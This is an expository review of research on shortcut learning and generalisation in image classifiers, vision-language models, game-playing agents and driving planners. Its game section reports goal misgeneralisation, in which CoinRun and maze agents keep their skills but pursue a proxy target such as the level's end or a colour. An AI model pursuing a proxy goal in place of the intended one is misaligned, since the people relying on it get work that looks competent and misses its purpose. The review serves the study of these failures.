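Extra pairings helped less than exceptions, even though they contributed many more crossed images. With 5% exceptions, about 2,200 of the 43,740 training images are crossed, or about 365 for each rare pairing if they are spread evenly. With three extra pairings, half of the pairings in training are crossed. But the two tests measure different abilities. The network trained with exceptions had already seen red 2s, and it may have learned them as a separate case. With extra pairings, it had to recognise a red 2 after seeing only 2s in other hues and other digits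 in red. For shape, accuracy on such held-out combinations averaged 76%, and was only 28% with the most harmful of the five tied factors. By the same reasoning, a model that has seen a few red steel blocks may label red steel correctly without having separated friction from colour.

In a further experiment, only one digit was tied to a hue. Every 2 was blue, but 3s and 4s were red and green equally often. Eulig and colleagues compare this to a world in which school buses are always yellow and other cars have many colours. Someone who has learned from the cars that colour doesn't determine the type of vehicle should recognise a red bus. The networks did not generalise in this way. Averaged over the factors tied to shape, ResNet18's accuracy on cases like the red and green 2s was 2 points higher than when every digit was tied. Accuracy improved noticeably only for lightness, by 27 points, and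 that figure varied widely with the choice of classes.

Automatic Shortcut Removal, which alters each image before classification to suppress easy features, did not solve the problem either. With 5% exceptions, it averaged 34% on hue, where plain ResNet18 scored 100%. Eulig and colleagues attribute the low score to a part of the method's training that rewards keeping the altered image close to the original, pixel by pixel. They consider passing their tests necessary for a good vision model, but not proof that it will do well on photographs.

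### New combinations and new values

DiagViB-6 tests pairs of classes that networks have already seen separately in training. A network in use may also encounter sizes or positions beyond those in its training images. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) tested both cases in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*. Their networks had to estimate the value of every factor in an image, such as an object's size and horizontal position. In principle, a network that has learned how each factor changes the picture could do this for any combination of values.

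The tests used four collections of small images. dSprites contains flat black-and-white shapes, and Shapes3D contains rendered objects in a simple room. MPI3D contains photographs of objects on a robot's finger and a rendered version of the same set-up. CelebGlow contains faces from a generative network, with adjustable age, hair colour and smile. The labels for these faces are less certain than the others because "older" is a direction inside the network rather than an input to known rules.

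Each collection includes every combination of its factors, so Schott and colleagues could choose what to leave out of training. On dSprites, for example, they made the following splits:

- For interpolation, they left out values at intervals, such as 7 of the 32 horizontal positions, with seen positions on both sides of each.
- For extrapolation, they left out the upper end of each range, such as the last 7 horizontal positions.
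- For new combinations, they kept only images with one of the first 4 of 40 orientations, or with one of the first 3 of 32 positions along either axis. Every value still appeared in training. But a shape that was both away from those two edges and turned further appeared only in the test.

Leaving out values of several factors at once removes most of the images from the training set. The extrapolation split on dSprites keeps 4 of 6 sizes, 32 of 40 orientations and 25 of 32 positions along each axis for training, or 33% of all combinations. A random split of about the same proportions served as the in-distribution test.

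The study compared 17 methods and trained more than 2,000 networks. Ten of the methods trained networks from scratch on labelled images, and some of these networks had built-in geometric symmetries. Three methods used networks pretrained on ImageNet photographs. The other four first learned a compact description of the images with little or no labelling, in the hope that each number in it would depend on a single factor. Researchers call such a description disentangled.

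The score for each factor is

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the factor)

A perfect predictor scores 100%, and one that always gives the factor's overall average scores about 0%. A negative score means even larger errors. ResNet50, trained from scratch, scored as follows:

| Images | Random split | New combinations | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 93% | 57% | 82% | 57% |
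| dSprites, rotations below 90° | 100% | 81% | 99% | 69% |
| Shapes3D | 100% | 100% | 99% | 63% |
| CelebGlow | 99% | 80% | 89% | 49% |
| MPI3D, photographs | 100% | 26% | 29% | 22% |
| MPI3D, rendered | 100% | 23% | 40% | 15% |

The score in the first row is 93% rather than 100% because some labels can't be inferred from the image. A square turned by 90 degrees looks the same as the original but has a different label. When Schott and colleagues limited rotations to less than 90 degrees, the score on the random split rose to 100%, but the drops in score on new combinations and in extrapolation remained.

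A simple explanation for the high scores on Shapes3D is that the floor, wall and object are always in nearly the same places, so a network can read each colour from a fixed spot. In the MPI3D images, it has to find the robot's finger first, and the finger appears in a different place when the camera height changes. Scores on the photographs and their rendered versions are similar, so the use of real photographs doesn't explain the poor results on MPI3D.

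A further analysis used images in which only one factor lay outside the values seen in training. The networks still estimated the other factors almost as well as on the random split, though less consistently. The large errors were in the unfamiliar factor, where most predictions were closer to the training average than the true value was. After training on small and medium objects, a network would typically underestimate the size of a large one. Different architectures made similar errors. On every collection except CelebGlow, their predictions for unfamiliar values correlated with each other at 0.57 or more, and negatively with the true values.

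Two hypothetical predictors help to interpret the 22% for extrapolation on the MPI3D photographs. Both estimate every value seen in training perfectly. For a value outside the training range, one predicts the nearest value seen in training, and the other predicts the training average. Averaged over the seven factors, the nearest-value predictor would score 78% and the average-value predictor 31%. The best of the 17 methods, a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet, scored 54%. Since the nearest-value predictor also never outputs a value absent from training, that limitation alone does not explain the networks' low scores.

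Some of these values may also have been impossible to infer. MPI3D numbers its object colours from 0 to 5, and training left out colour 5. A network can't work out the number of an unfamiliar colour unless the numbering follows some visible order. This explains part of the gap to 100%, but not the gap to 78%, because the nearest-value predictor also gets that colour wrong.

Schott and colleagues conclude that no method learned the mechanism that produces the images. The disentangling methods did no better than ordinary networks. The final stage of such a method scored at least 99% on all splits when the researchers gave it the true factor values, so the fault lies in the step from image to description. Blurring, noise and other random alterations of the training images did not improve the average extrapolation score. The networks did keep the factors apart to some extent, since an unfamiliar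 size had little effect on their estimates of colour.

### Photorealistic animals

*PUG* (2023), from researchers at Meta, applied the same approach to images that look more like photographs. The researchers loaded three-dimensional models of animals and complete scenes into the Unreal Engine, a program for making video games. A short script sends the engine a value for each factor, and the engine adjusts the scene, freezes it and returns a picture. Each picture takes about a second on one graphics processor.

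The animal collection contains every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera angles, for a total of 215,040 images. The backgrounds range from a desert to a museum. Each animal has either its natural surface or one that looks like grass, sky or asphalt. Rendering took about an hour on 64 processors. Images of an elephant on a road and in a museum form a matched pair because they use the same elephant model, whereas photographs from those two places would usually show different elephants.

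To study new values and new combinations together, the researchers withheld some values of one factor from all but C of the animals. Suppose they withhold 14 of the 64 backgrounds. With C = 0, no training image shows any of these 14, so the test uses entirely new backgrounds. With C = 10, ten animals appear on all 64 backgrounds in training, and the test shows the other 60 animals on the 14 withheld ones, so it uses new combinations of familiar animals and backgrounds.

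ResNet50, trained to name the animal in each image, reached more than 99% accuracy on the training images. When trained with 50 backgrounds, it correctly named the animal in about 80% of images with the other 14. Accuracy fell sharply when only 30 backgrounds were used in training. Showing more of the animals against every background lowered accuracy, even though the network then saw the withheld backgrounds during training. With textures, by contrast, showing at least ten animals in every texture improved accuracy on the other animals.

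The fall probably occurs because the extra images create a spurious correlation. With C = 10, the 14 backgrounds appear in training only behind the ten unrestricted animals, so a network can learn to rule out the other 60 when it sees one of these backgrounds. The test images show only those 60. With C = 0, the network never sees the 14 backgrounds in training, so it can't learn this rule. The same problem arises with textures, but the extra images may help more there. Without them, a network has still seen 50 backgrounds and probably learned to ignore scenery, but it has seen only natural surfaces and never an animal covered in grass. One could check this explanation by looking at the wrong answers. If the network uses the background, most of them should be one of the ten unrestricted animals.

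A network trained on medium-sized animals also did well on small and large ones, but one trained only on small animals did worse on medium and large ones. The two training ranges were equally narrow, so performance depended on which sizes the range covered as well as how wide it was.

### Classifiers trained on photographs

Most image models learn from photographs that nobody has arranged by factor. Rendered images can still show how such a model responds to a change in one factor, but not which correlation in its training data is responsible. For this purpose, the researchers behind *PUG* rendered 724 objects from 151 of ImageNet's classes. They changed one factor at a time, which gave 88,328 images. Four of the eleven models they tested scored as follows:

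| Model | ImageNet photographs | Varied background | Varied size | Varied texture | Varied light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 81.5% | 29.5% | 35.7% | 27.0% | 13.6% |
| ViT-Large | 85.8% | 34.6% | 46.4% | 42.9% | 8.9% |
| Swin | 83.6% | 42.0% | 52.9% | 40.1% | 19.1% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72.8% | 33.0% | 50.6% | 41.1% | 4.3% |

Accuracy on photographs was a poor predictor of these scores. ViT-Large was the best on ImageNet, but Swin did better when background, size or light varied. CLIP ViT-L/14 was nearly nine points behind ResNet50 on photographs but ahead of it on every rendered factor except light. Across all eleven models, there was no statistically significant relationship between accuracy on photographs and scores on rendered objects.

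The low scores are harder to interpret. When a classifier fails on a rendered teapot in a subway station, the background may have caused the error, or the classifier may not recognise that teapot in any setting. The researchers note that the objects vary considerably in quality. Counting only objects that the classifier recognises in at least one plain setting would isolate the effect of the background. Comparisons between classifiers are safer, because all of them received the same images.

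### Matching pictures with captions

CLIP and similar models consist of two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and training brings the embeddings of matching images and captions close together. Such a model can classify an image by choosing the caption whose embedding is closest to the image's. If one of the captions is implausible, however, the model can choose correctly without using the image. *PUG* gives an example from ARO, a collection of caption tests, in which the model must choose between a horse eating grass and grass eating a horse.

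The researchers therefore rendered scenes in which both captions are equally plausible. One caption might put an elephant on the left and a camel on the right, while the other swaps them. Guessing would score about 50%. Ten models scored 47% to 52% on left-right captions for pictures with one animal, and 53% to 56% for pictures with two. The caption tests also covered top and bottom, colours and textures, and the best score on any of them was 67%. Most of the models could identify the scene from ten possible backgrounds, so they could recognise at least some of the content of the rendered pictures.

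Training on rendered images made little difference to this weakness. The researchers fine-tuned a CLIP model on about 250,000 captioned renderings that included spatial relations. Its average score on ARO rose from 57% to 65%, but its score on left and right with one animal rose only from 49.8% to 50.8%, and its score with two animals fell slightly. Someone looking only at ARO would have concluded that the model had improved at relations between objects.

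They also used the animal grid to examine the embeddings directly. Moving a penguin from a village square to a restaurant shifts the image's embedding, and so does the same move for a cat. If the model represents the background separately from the animal, the two shifts should be parallel. On a scale where 1 means exactly parallel and 0 means unrelated, nine models averaged 0.78 for changes of background, but only 0.15 for texture and 0.06 for size. Captions describing the same changes averaged between 0.71 and 0.87. The image networks represented texture and size much less consistently than the text networks did. These results do not show which of these features a model uses when it picks a caption.

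Models released after 2023 still have this weakness. *CompoSET* (2026) tested 22 models with separate image and text networks on naturalistic scenes that differ by a single edit, and found that they performed at or below chance.

### Vision-language models in 2026

Many newer vision-language models pass the image to a language model, which writes an answer. Esfahani, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?*, tested three small open models of this kind: LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5, each with seven or eight billion parameters. LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023 and the other two from 2025, so none is a leading model today. But the test's design is the closest recent counterpart to the experiments with tied factors.

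Esfahani and colleagues rendered 500 scenes in eleven versions each, one physically correct and the others with a single error, such as a missing shadow, a wrong reflection or an object floating above its support. Each faulty version matches the correct one except for the error and a few adjustments that some errors require. The model has to detect whether a picture contains an error and identify which kind it is. The researchers fine-tuned the models on 300 of the scenes.

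A model could learn to recognise errors from traces of the editing, such as a faint halo where the program has pasted something in. The tests therefore used three groups of 50 new scenes. In the standard group, the program created errors by the same methods as in training. The second group had unfamiliar objects, materials and lighting. The third looked like the training scenes, but the program created each kind of error by a different method. For example, the program can give an object a wrong shadow by changing the light or by copying in a shadow from another rendering of the scene. The third group used whichever of these methods was left out of training.

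The LLaVA-1.5 scores below are F1 scores, averaged over all the possible answers. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of actual cases it finds. Plain accuracy would be misleading because ten of eleven pictures contain an error, so a model that always reported an error would be right 91% of the time.

| Test scenes | Error or no error | Kind of error |
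|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.8% | 64.0% |
| Unfamiliar appearance | 86.7% | 52.4% |
| Unfamiliar method of creating errors | 77.9% | 40.8% |

The drop from 64.0% to 40.8% suggests that LLaVA-1.5 relied partly on how the program had made the errors, since the meaning of each error and the general look of the scenes stayed the same. The second method may also produce errors that are harder to see, although Esfahani and colleagues matched the size of the affected area and the strength of the change to reduce this risk. A direct check would be to train another copy of the model on the second method. If it then scored about 64% on those scenes, their errors would be no harder. Some of what the model learned did carry over, because 40.8% is far above the roughly 9% expected from guessing among eleven answers. Human raters scored 82.0% on the standard scenes, well above the model's 64.0%.

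*RealityBench* (2026), by Perrault, Takiar and colleagues from the company Relantic, is the best source for a broader picture of current models. They tested 26 vision-language models on 1,378 images of rooftop solar installation and car repair, rendered in Blender. Their program imitates a phone camera, including shaky hands and missed focus. Because the exact state of each scene is known, the program can check answers to questions such as how far a solar panel stands above the roof or whether a bolt is missing. On three of these questions, model rankings were similar for photographs.

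The best models could usually read printed text in the picture, such as labels and number plates, unless it was long or unusual. They were weak at reading a tape measure and at judging small parts or spatial relations. The models judged 75% of upright tape measures to be leaning. Mistakes like this accounted for most of the pictures they wrongly rejected as unsuitable for documenting the work. Perrault and colleagues retested nine models, asking for the verdict on the picture last or not at all, and the misreadings did not change for seven of them.

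The 75% could mean that the models are bad at detecting the angle, or that they tend to answer "leaning" regardless of the image. Distinguishing the two also requires the share of leaning tapes that they call leaning. If that is also 75%, their answers do not depend on the angle. Nobody controlled the training data of these 26 models, so the figure doesn't identify a learned shortcut either. One possible shortcut is using the tape's angle to the edge of the picture. On a pitched roof, or in a photograph taken with a tilted phone, a tape that stands square to the roof can look slanted. Because the scenes are simulated, a tester could render the same tape with the roof or the camera at different angles and see whether the answers change.

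## Game-playing agents tested in generated levels

An agent in a game takes a long series of actions, and a tester can watch where they lead, whereas an image classifier gives only one answer per picture. The agents described here were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts a network to make actions that led to reward more frequent. Their games generate new levels automatically, so a tester can change one feature of every level and keep the rest the same. Most of the experiments date from 2021 and 2022 and used small networks trained from scratch on a single game.

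### A coin at the end of every level

CoinRun is a simple platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past several obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The character dies if it hits an obstacle. The coin gives the only reward, and the level ends when the character collects it, dies or runs out of time.

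The original tests measured how well agents handled new levels of the same kind. The coin was at the far right in every level, so the tests could not distinguish an agent heading for the coin from one just heading right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin in its usual place, then tested them on levels with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ran on to the end of the level and often missed the coin. The result was the same for ten random seeds.

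The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation: an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what earns the reward. They plot how often this happened but give no percentages in the text. Because an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway, they also measured how often agents would collect an invisible coin. Agents missed the visible coin less often than the invisible one, even when the coin had always been at the end of the level in training, so the visible coin had some influence on where they went.

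The researchers then trained agents with the coin at a random spot in a small share of the levels. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), the first version of the study, lists shares of 0, 2, 3, 6 and 11%. With 2%, or about 2,000 levels, the failures fell to roughly a third, and larger shares reduced them further. At the 2% share, an agent that ignored the coin would have lost at most 2% of its possible reward in training, but this was enough to change what the agents learned.

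In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment and got the same failure. They also found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the last fifth of the level could collect them anywhere.

### How many exceptions an agent needs

The 2% figure does not hold for other games. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built three small maze games and varied the share of training levels in which the intended target did not coincide with the feature that usually accompanied it. In the first game, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner. Agents kept going to the corner until about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. The second game, with keys and chests, also needed about 10%. In the third, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was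 enough.

They also prove that a small share may not be enough. Suppose each level gives a reward between 0 and 1, and the two targets conflict in a share α of the levels. Pursuing the wrong target then lowers the average reward by at most α, so training that stops within α of the best possible average may produce an agent that pursues the wrong target. The proof shows only that this can happen, and CoinRun agents did much better than this worst case when the share was 2%.

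Searching for failures can make the rare levels more common in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used programs that estimate the agent's regret on each level, which is the gap between the best possible reward and the agent's own, and train the agent more on levels with high regret. The most advanced version could also make small edits to levels, and it computed the best possible reward exactly. It prevented the failure in all three games, even when the targets conflicted in only 1 of every 100,000 levels the generator produced. But when this version had to estimate the best possible reward from the agent's past attempts, it did worse than ordinary random sampling in the game with keys and chests. The agent had rarely achieved a high reward on the informative levels, so the program underestimated the regret there.

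### Lost skill or wrong target

An agent that dies on the way and an agent that runs past the coin both get no reward, so the reward alone doesn't distinguish them. Langosco and colleagues therefore counted agents that died or got stuck as having lost their skill, and agents that reached the end without the coin as having pursued the wrong target. Moving the coin doesn't change the platforms or enemies, so the agent keeps its skill. For comparison, their conference slides show an agent that fails because they changed the contrast of the image it sees.

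The two failures need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with one model of how the world changes and another of what is rewarding. A better model of the world would make the agent more skilful, but if its model of reward is wrong, it would also pursue the wrong target more effectively.

"Reaching the end" still leaves open what the agent is heading for. It might be the wall at the end of the level, or the agent might simply move right whenever it can. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the character walk through the end wall. The three possible rules predict the following:

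| Rule | Coin at the end | Coin moved | End wall made passable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | Collects it | Collects it | Goes to the coin |
| Go to the end wall | Collects it | Usually misses it | Stays at the wall |
| Move right | Collects it | Usually misses it | Walks through the wall |

The agent walked through in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, as the third rule predicts.

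The network's second output estimates the reward still to come. Across 950 images, this estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no significant difference to it. The estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent kept going. So the same network had learned two different substitutes for the coin, and using the estimate to predict the agent's behavior would have given the wrong answer.

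Langosco and colleagues also propose a general definition of goal misgeneralisation. They compare two explanations of an agent's path: that it pursues some goal, or that it follows a fixed table of reactions to what is directly ahead. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the test reward is low but the path is more probable under the first explanation. They checked this definition on scripted paths through a grid. A path to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for a path that wandered at random unless it met a familiar route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in large games, so for CoinRun they counted outcomes instead.

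### Mazes, keys and chests

In the study's first maze game, the cheese was always in the top right corner during training. When the cheese was elsewhere in the test, the agent still went to the corner. Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner and enlarged the region step by step. The agent kept using location until the region was quite large, long after location had stopped being a perfect guide. In CoinRun, by contrast, Shah and colleagues found that a fifth of the level was enough.

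The second maze game had no special location. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding cases where the red line blocked the way, the agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases, so it followed colour rather than shape. It also followed colour in the 2021 version, which used a gem and a star.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, extended this test to 108 agents and 276 pairs of objects. They trained each agent to find one object, or first one and then another, and recorded which object of each pair it reached first in 100 mazes. Each agent's choices were fairly consistent. Scores given to the objects based on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 90% of the rest. But shape generally mattered more than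 colour, the reverse of the earlier result. The mazes, objects and training differed, so this is not a strict replication, but it does mean that the earlier 89% can't be taken as a general preference for colour. Agents trained on two objects also continued to favour features of the first, even when the second did not share them, so someone who examined only the last stage of training would have missed a cause of their behaviour.

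In the game with keys and chests, only opening a chest gives a reward, and each chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It sometimes tried to reach the collected keys displayed in the corner of the screen.

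### Did the training reward determine the target?

In training, the coin and the end of the level were as firmly tied as the digits and hues in DiagViB-6, so the CoinRun agent's rewards fit both a rule of collecting the coin and a rule of reaching the end. One can therefore argue that the agent did nothing wrong. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) maintains that the goal was correctly specified, because the agent received a reward if and only if it collected the coin. That is true of the program that assigns rewards, which would also score every test level correctly, but the agent receives only the rewards from the levels it plays.

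Langosco and colleagues largely accept the objection. They call the relation between situations and reward underspecified, and say the failure is unavoidable unless the agent's built-in preferences happen to match the designer's. The second maze game does not even have an intended answer. Choosing the yellow gem is a mistake if the agent should collect lines, but not if it should collect yellow things, and training did not establish which goal was correct.

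*CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) shows how little information agents lacked in the coin game. The researchers retrained the standard agent, and it failed as before. They then let another agent continue learning in the test levels without rewards. Its algorithm compared the new scenes with those from training and produced two candidate rewards. The agent needed only one more bit of information, which of the two was intended, to pursue the coin. An agent that wasn't given that bit pursued the average of the two rewards.

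The objection does not apply to the experiments with exceptions. In one, 1% of levels had the cheese away from the corner, and only the cheese earned a reward in those levels. Ordinary training still produced agents that went to the corner. The training reward did determine the target, but the difference in reward between the cheese and the corner was too small for the agents to learn it. The original CoinRun test shows which of two equally rewarded targets an agent adopts, and adding exceptions shows how much evidence it takes to change the agent's choice.

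### Worlds with an adjustable causal graph

CoinRun has fixed rules, so testers can't use it to find out which kinds of causal structure are hard to learn. In *Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Ke, Didolkar and colleagues built two sets of environments in which the tester knows the causal graph, which has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. The tester can vary the graph's size in both sets and its shape in one. The researchers used the environments to test world models, which here are networks that receive a picture and an action and predict what happens next. The pictures show a few blocks on a five-by-five grid.

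In the "physics" environments, an action pushes one block by one square. A heavier block pushes a lighter one along if the square behind the lighter one is free, but a lighter block can't move a heavier one. Colour indicates weight. In the systematic version, darker blocks are heavier, so a model could place a block of an unfamiliar shade in the right order. In the version where colours are matched to weights arbitrarily, a model would have to push a block of a new colour against others to learn its weight.

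In the "chemistry" environments, an action is an intervention on the colour of one block, which may change the colours of the blocks that it affects, according to a table of probabilities. The tester can specify the graph or draw one at random. Three shapes with five blocks are:

| Graph | Arrows | Number of arrows | Other blocks that can change when the first is set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collider | From each of four blocks to the fifth | 4 | 1 |
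| Chain | From each block to the next | 4 | 4 |
| Full | From each block to all later ones | 10 | 4 |

Most networks do not contain an explicit graph to compare with the true one, so Ke and colleagues scored the networks' predictions after one, five and ten random actions in new episodes. This included a ranking test of whether the predicted state was closer to the true state than to other states. They also tested some models in environments with a similar graph. Finally, they gave an agent a picture of a desired arrangement and measured how often it could use the model to produce that arrangement.

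Models that represent each block separately did better than those with a single representation of the whole scene. A modular network, which can also represent that one block affects another but not the reverse, did best in most settings. Chains and full graphs were considerably harder than colliders. A chain has as many arrows as a collider, so the difficulty comes at least partly from effects that pass through several blocks. All effects in these environments are immediate, which Ke and colleagues call a major limitation.

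More blocks also made prediction harder. In the physics environments, the modular network's ranking scores after ten actions fell from over 90% with three blocks to about 50% with five. Some of this drop may come from more frequent collisions between blocks. When blocks are placed at random, a random push causes a collision about 7% of the time with three blocks and 13% with five.

Good predictions did not guarantee success at the tasks. Most models had fairly good ranking scores in the physics environments but did only slightly better than random actions at producing the desired arrangement, especially with more blocks. The rarity of collisions may also help explain this, since a model can predict about 87% of single pushes among five blocks without knowing any weights. A separate score for pushes that cause a collision would show whether a model has learned which blocks are heavier.

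## Driving planners tested on objects that should not matter

A driving planner is a program that takes a description or images of the road and outputs the path the car should follow. Many planners learn by imitation, training on recordings of human driving to predict what the driver did. Streets contain many objects that should not affect the car's path, such as mailboxes and billboards. A planner may learn to react to some of them because they were often in view when drivers braked.

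### Braking because the brake light is on

A planner can even mistake an effect of braking for its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on as soon as the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light reliably indicates braking, so the network learns to brake when it is on. On the road, the network controls the brake itself, so the light can't come on until the network brakes, and a network that waits for the light doesn't brake. A second network, trained on the same images with the dashboard masked, has to use the pedestrian in front of the car to decide when to brake, and it drives well.

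Testing on more recordings doesn't reveal the mistake, because a human still operates the brake in them. Suppose a recording has ten frames per second, and the driver brakes once a minute for three seconds. The driver's action changes only twice in every 600 frames, so a rule that repeats the driver's previous action is right about 99.7% of the time. But if the rule controls the car and starts with the brake off, it never brakes.

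De Haan and colleagues produced this failure in five simulated control tasks by adding the previous action to the network's input. In the video game Pong, for example, they drew it on the screen as a small number. Networks given the number predicted the expert's moves on held-out data better than networks without it, but scored lower when they played. The researchers also reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who trained planners in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A planner given the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one without it, but averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other planner, with wide variation around both averages.

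To find the true causes, de Haan and colleagues trained one network that could ignore any chosen part of its input. They ran it with different parts switched off and used the rewards to work out which parts to keep. In Pong, the resulting network used the ball and paddles, ignored the number, and did as well as a comparable network that had never seen the number. They did not try this method on realistic driving.

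### Scenes with planted faults

SpurGen is a set of 400 simulated road scenes for testing whether an audit can find a planner's reactions to irrelevant objects. A June 2026 preprint introduces both SpurGen and an audit called CADET. No outside group appears to have tested either. CADET works on a finished planner, whereas methods such as *CausalVAD* add a module that is meant to remove spurious associations during training.

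SpurGen's scenes are lists of objects with positions and velocities rather than images. They are divided about equally between sun, rain and night. The planner in the main test is also artificial. Its rules make it brake for pedestrians and for vehicles in its path or about to cut in. It is extra cautious with pedestrians at night and, in rain, with vehicles cutting in. The researchers then added two faults, making the planner brake for mailboxes in all conditions and for billboards only in sunshine. They therefore know which reactions are faults, whereas nobody knows this for a planner that learned from recordings. Success on SpurGen shows that an audit can find these planted faults, but not how often real planners have similar ones.

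### How CADET flags a mailbox

CADET first measures each object's influence on the planned path. It runs the planner on the full scene and again without the object, then calculates the distance between the two paths. It divides this distance by the largest such distance for any object in the scene, so influence ranges from 0 to 1.

A planner should react to a pedestrian in front of it, so an object's influence on the plan isn't enough to identify a fault. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) also removes objects one at a time, and calls an object relevant if its removal changes the planned speed or path enough. SpurGen's mailboxes would be relevant by that definition, because the planner brakes for them.

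CADET therefore also calculates a physics score, which estimates whether the object could get in the car's way. It is a product of three terms: the detector's confidence that the object is there, a weight for the type of object, and the larger of two scores based on its position and movement. An object off to the side or behind the car scores close to 0, and one ahead in the car's corridor scores high. The score does not depend on what the planner does. The two measures are combined as follows:

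flag score = influence × (1 − physics score) × (1 + λ × variation)

Variation is how much the object's influence differs between environments such as sun and rain, and λ sets how much this counts. Variation has no effect on SpurGen, because CADET is given each object in only one environment. CADET flags an object if its flag score exceeds 0.5, unless its physics score is at least 0.6.

The average mailbox has an influence of 0.84 and a physics score of 0.06. Its flag score is 0.84 × (1 − 0.06) = 0.79, so CADET flags it. The last column below shows the flag score calculated the same way from the averages for each type of object.

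| Object | Number | Influence | Physics score | Flag score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in the path or cutting in | 402 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Pedestrian | 153 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| Tree | 851 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mailbox | 204 | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.79 |
| Billboard | 171 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The average influence of billboards is misleading because billboards don't affect the planner in rain or at night. Sunny scenes make up about a third of the total, so a billboard's influence in those scenes must be about 0.75, which is high enough to flag.

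Because CADET divides each object's influence by the largest influence in the scene, it can flag an object that barely affects the path. If the only other object on a street is a distant parked car, its influence is 1 even if removing it moves the path by only a millimetre. Such tiny changes do occur in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, where the planner's output varied slightly when the same objects were listed in a different order. Requiring a minimum change in the path would prevent these false alarms.

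### Comparison with simpler audits

The researchers compared CADET with three simpler audits of the same planner. The first flags every object with high influence, and the second flags every object with a low physics score. The third looks for types of object whose influence differs between sun, rain and night, on the theory that true causes act the same way in all conditions. In the table, precision is the share of flagged objects that are real faults, and recall is the share of faults that the audit flags.

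| Audit | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with the most sensor noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence only | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Physics score only | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Variation between environments | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| CADET | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

For every 100 faults, CADET finds 89 and raises about 5 false alarms. Influence alone finds 92 but raises about 180 false alarms, mostly for vehicles and pedestrians that the planner is right to react to. The physics score alone flags hundreds of trees that the planner ignores. The third audit finds the billboards but misses the mailboxes, whose influence is the same in all conditions. It also wrongly flags pedestrians and vehicles cutting in, because the planner's caution towards them rightly varies with the conditions.

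Two of the rival audits are parts of CADET, so the table mainly shows that the parts work better together. The 0.95 is also partly due to SpurGen's design. SpurGen usually puts its spurious objects beside the road, and the physics score treats objects there as harmless, so the correct answers and the audit rest on the same assumption. CADET mostly makes errors on objects that fit this assumption less clearly, such as mailboxes at the edge of the lane and slow, distant vehicles about to cut in. It also misses faults that have little effect on the path. On a version of the planner with weaker faults, its F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.61.

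CADET can also hide the flagged objects from the planner. The researchers score how stable the planner's path is when irrelevant objects change, where 1 means the path stays the same. Hiding the flagged objects raised this score from 0.46 to 0.95 and left a separate score for the response to real hazards at 0.69. Hiding every object with high influence raised stability to 0.97 but lowered the hazard score to 0.17.

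### The same audit on recorded traffic

The researchers then audited SparseDrive, a public planner trained on real driving, using 4,016 detected road users in 81 frames from nuScenes, a collection of drives recorded with cameras and other sensors. There were no planted faults to check against, so they used the physics score, counting road users as relevant if they scored at least 0.6 and irrelevant if they scored below 0.2.

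Removing a relevant road user changed SparseDrive's planned path by 4.6% on average, while removing an irrelevant one changed it by 0.5%. SparseDrive therefore mostly reacts to the road users that the physics score marks as important. However, this only shows that the planner and the score agree, so it can't reveal cases where both are wrong.

The most influential irrelevant road user in each frame changed the path by 4.8% on average. The researchers conclude that SparseDrive sometimes depends as heavily on an irrelevant road user as on an average relevant one. Comparing the most influential irrelevant road user with the most influential relevant one in the same frame would be fairer, because the largest of many values is usually well above their average.

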